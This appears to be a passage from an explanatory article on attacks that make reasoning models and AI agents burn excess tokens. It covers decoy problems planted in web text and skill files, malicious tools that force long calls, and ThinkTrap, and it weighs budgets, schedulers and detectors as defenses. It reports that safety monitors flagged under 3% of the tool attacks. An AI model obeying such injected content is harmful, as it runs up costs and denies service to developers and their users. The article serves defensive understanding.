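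Models can also reason for too long without any attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing a necessary fact from simple arithmetic problems raised DeepSeek-R1's average output from 202 to 2,319 tokens. More confusing versions, found by an automated search, raised it to 3,589. Gemini 2.5 Flash's output barely changed on either version of these easy problems, but it roughly quadrupled on harder ones.

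### Who pays for the extra tokens

An attacker who pays for API access by the token pays for every extra token he generates. He might still generate them to slow the service down for others, but he can't run up the provider's costs for free. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee can, because the provider bears the cost of each extra token. If an attacker steals a developer's API key, the developer is charged for the tokens.

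If a stranger's email makes the model reason for longer, the developer pays for the extra reasoning each time the assistant summarizes the email, and the stranger pays nothing. Kumar, Roh and colleagues tested this in *OverThink* (2025) by adding an unrelated, time-consuming problem to web text that a model used to answer a question. OpenAI's o1 worked on the problem in its hidden reasoning and then answered the user's question as usual. Its average reasoning rose from 160 to 7,440 tokens (46-fold) on one set of questions and from 570 to 7,150 (13-fold) on another. Despite the different multiples, o1 wrote roughly 7,000 extra tokens in both cases, and its accuracy didn't fall.

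At $10 per million output tokens, 7,000 tokens cost 7 cents. One such email would hardly matter to the developer, but a web page that assistants read 100,000 times would cost their developers $7,000 in total. *CODE* (2026) describes a similar attack through documents in a searchable collection, where one document can affect the answers to many questions.

A puzzle that lengthens reasoning when a user submits it doesn't necessarily do so when someone else puts it in content the model reads. When Kumar and colleagues tried the method from *ReasoningBomb* on o1 for comparison, reasoning grew only about 1.1-fold. The model may be less likely to solve a puzzle that the user didn't ask about.

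The latest version of the paper also covers coding agents. The added problem usually worked best in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Reasoning grew 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. All the programs still passed their tests, so a developer who checked only the finished work would have found nothing wrong.

### Agent loops

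An agent calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, often many times for one task. A length limit normally applies to each reply, so with a limit of $M$ tokens and $n$ rounds the agent can write up to $nM$ tokens. The input grows too, because the agent's code sends the conversation again in every round. If the conversation starts with $c$ tokens and each round adds $a$, the total input over $n$ rounds is

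$$nc + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A context that starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each round adds up to 290,000 input tokens over 20 rounds. Prompt caching makes most of them cheaper, but not free.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious tool that makes an agent write long, unnecessary calls before the tool returns the correct result. They tested six models in an emulator, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply. Average output per task was 87 to 1,298 tokens without the attack and 57,000 to 90,000 with it. The largest increase, 658-fold, was on Mistral Large, which normally needed 87 tokens. Depending on the model and test set, the attack worked and the agent still completed its task in 76% to 96% of cases. Other work on the same server ran at about half its normal speed.

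Two safety models that reviewed the whole exchange each flagged less than 3% of the attacks. The agent also flagged less than 3% when prompted to check its own behavior. The safety models look for harmful content, and these exchanges contained none. The agent treated the long calls as a required part of using the tool.

This attacker has to operate a tool that the agent is connected to, so he needs more access than the stranger. The stranger can't answer the agent's calls one by one, but he could still lengthen the loop if his email persuaded the agent to look up many things.

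### Limits and the work they interrupt

A token budget limits how much computation a request can use, but a low limit also cuts off legitimate answers. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked their own server, which ran a model with 8 billion weights on four older consumer graphics cards. Limiting output to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the server still slowed down considerably at 256. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable, which is too short for many ordinary answers. A larger server could allow longer replies. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) also found that strict length limits work, but argues that they defeat the purpose of models meant to read whole code repositories.

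For agents, limits have to apply to the whole task. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on total tokens and tool calls capped the damage, but the attack generally used up the full allowance. A long, legitimate programming job would run into the same limits.

A fixed time limit, such as 30 seconds, also starts to cut off legitimate requests when an attack slows the server, because the same reply takes longer to generate. When the limit is reached, the application has to cancel the request on the server, or the model may go on generating a reply that nobody will read.

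Quotas per customer should count tokens as well as requests, because Li and colleagues' attack sent only ten requests a minute, which many services allow. As a defense, they had more success with a scheduler that interrupts each request after a set number of tokens, such as 1,024, and moves it to the back of the queue. This stopped a single attacker from blocking a larger server, but it also slowed legitimate requests for long answers, and they warn that several attackers together could still fill the queue. Quotas offer less protection against a content author, because his text uses up the victim's quota. If the stranger's emails exhaust the developer's daily allowance, her customers lose their assistant until the next day.

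Detecting repetition did little against the attack in the same tests. The detector looked for recurring sequences of four tokens, but the long replies kept changing their wording. Checking every reply also slowed the server before the attack had any effect. A stricter detector could stop legitimate text that repeats itself, such as a long table of deliveries. If the provider hides the reasoning, the developer can't check it for repetition.

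Unlike the provider, the developer knows how many tokens her task normally takes. Two-line summaries rarely need more than 200 tokens, so that limit hardly affects her users if the model answers directly. With a reasoning model, the limit may also have to cover the reasoning, and if the reasoning uses all of it, she pays for an empty reply. She could instead record the usual number of tokens per summary and have her code set aside any email that needs ten times as many. This would occasionally catch a long contract that really is hard to summarize, and the manager would have to read it herself or approve the extra cost.
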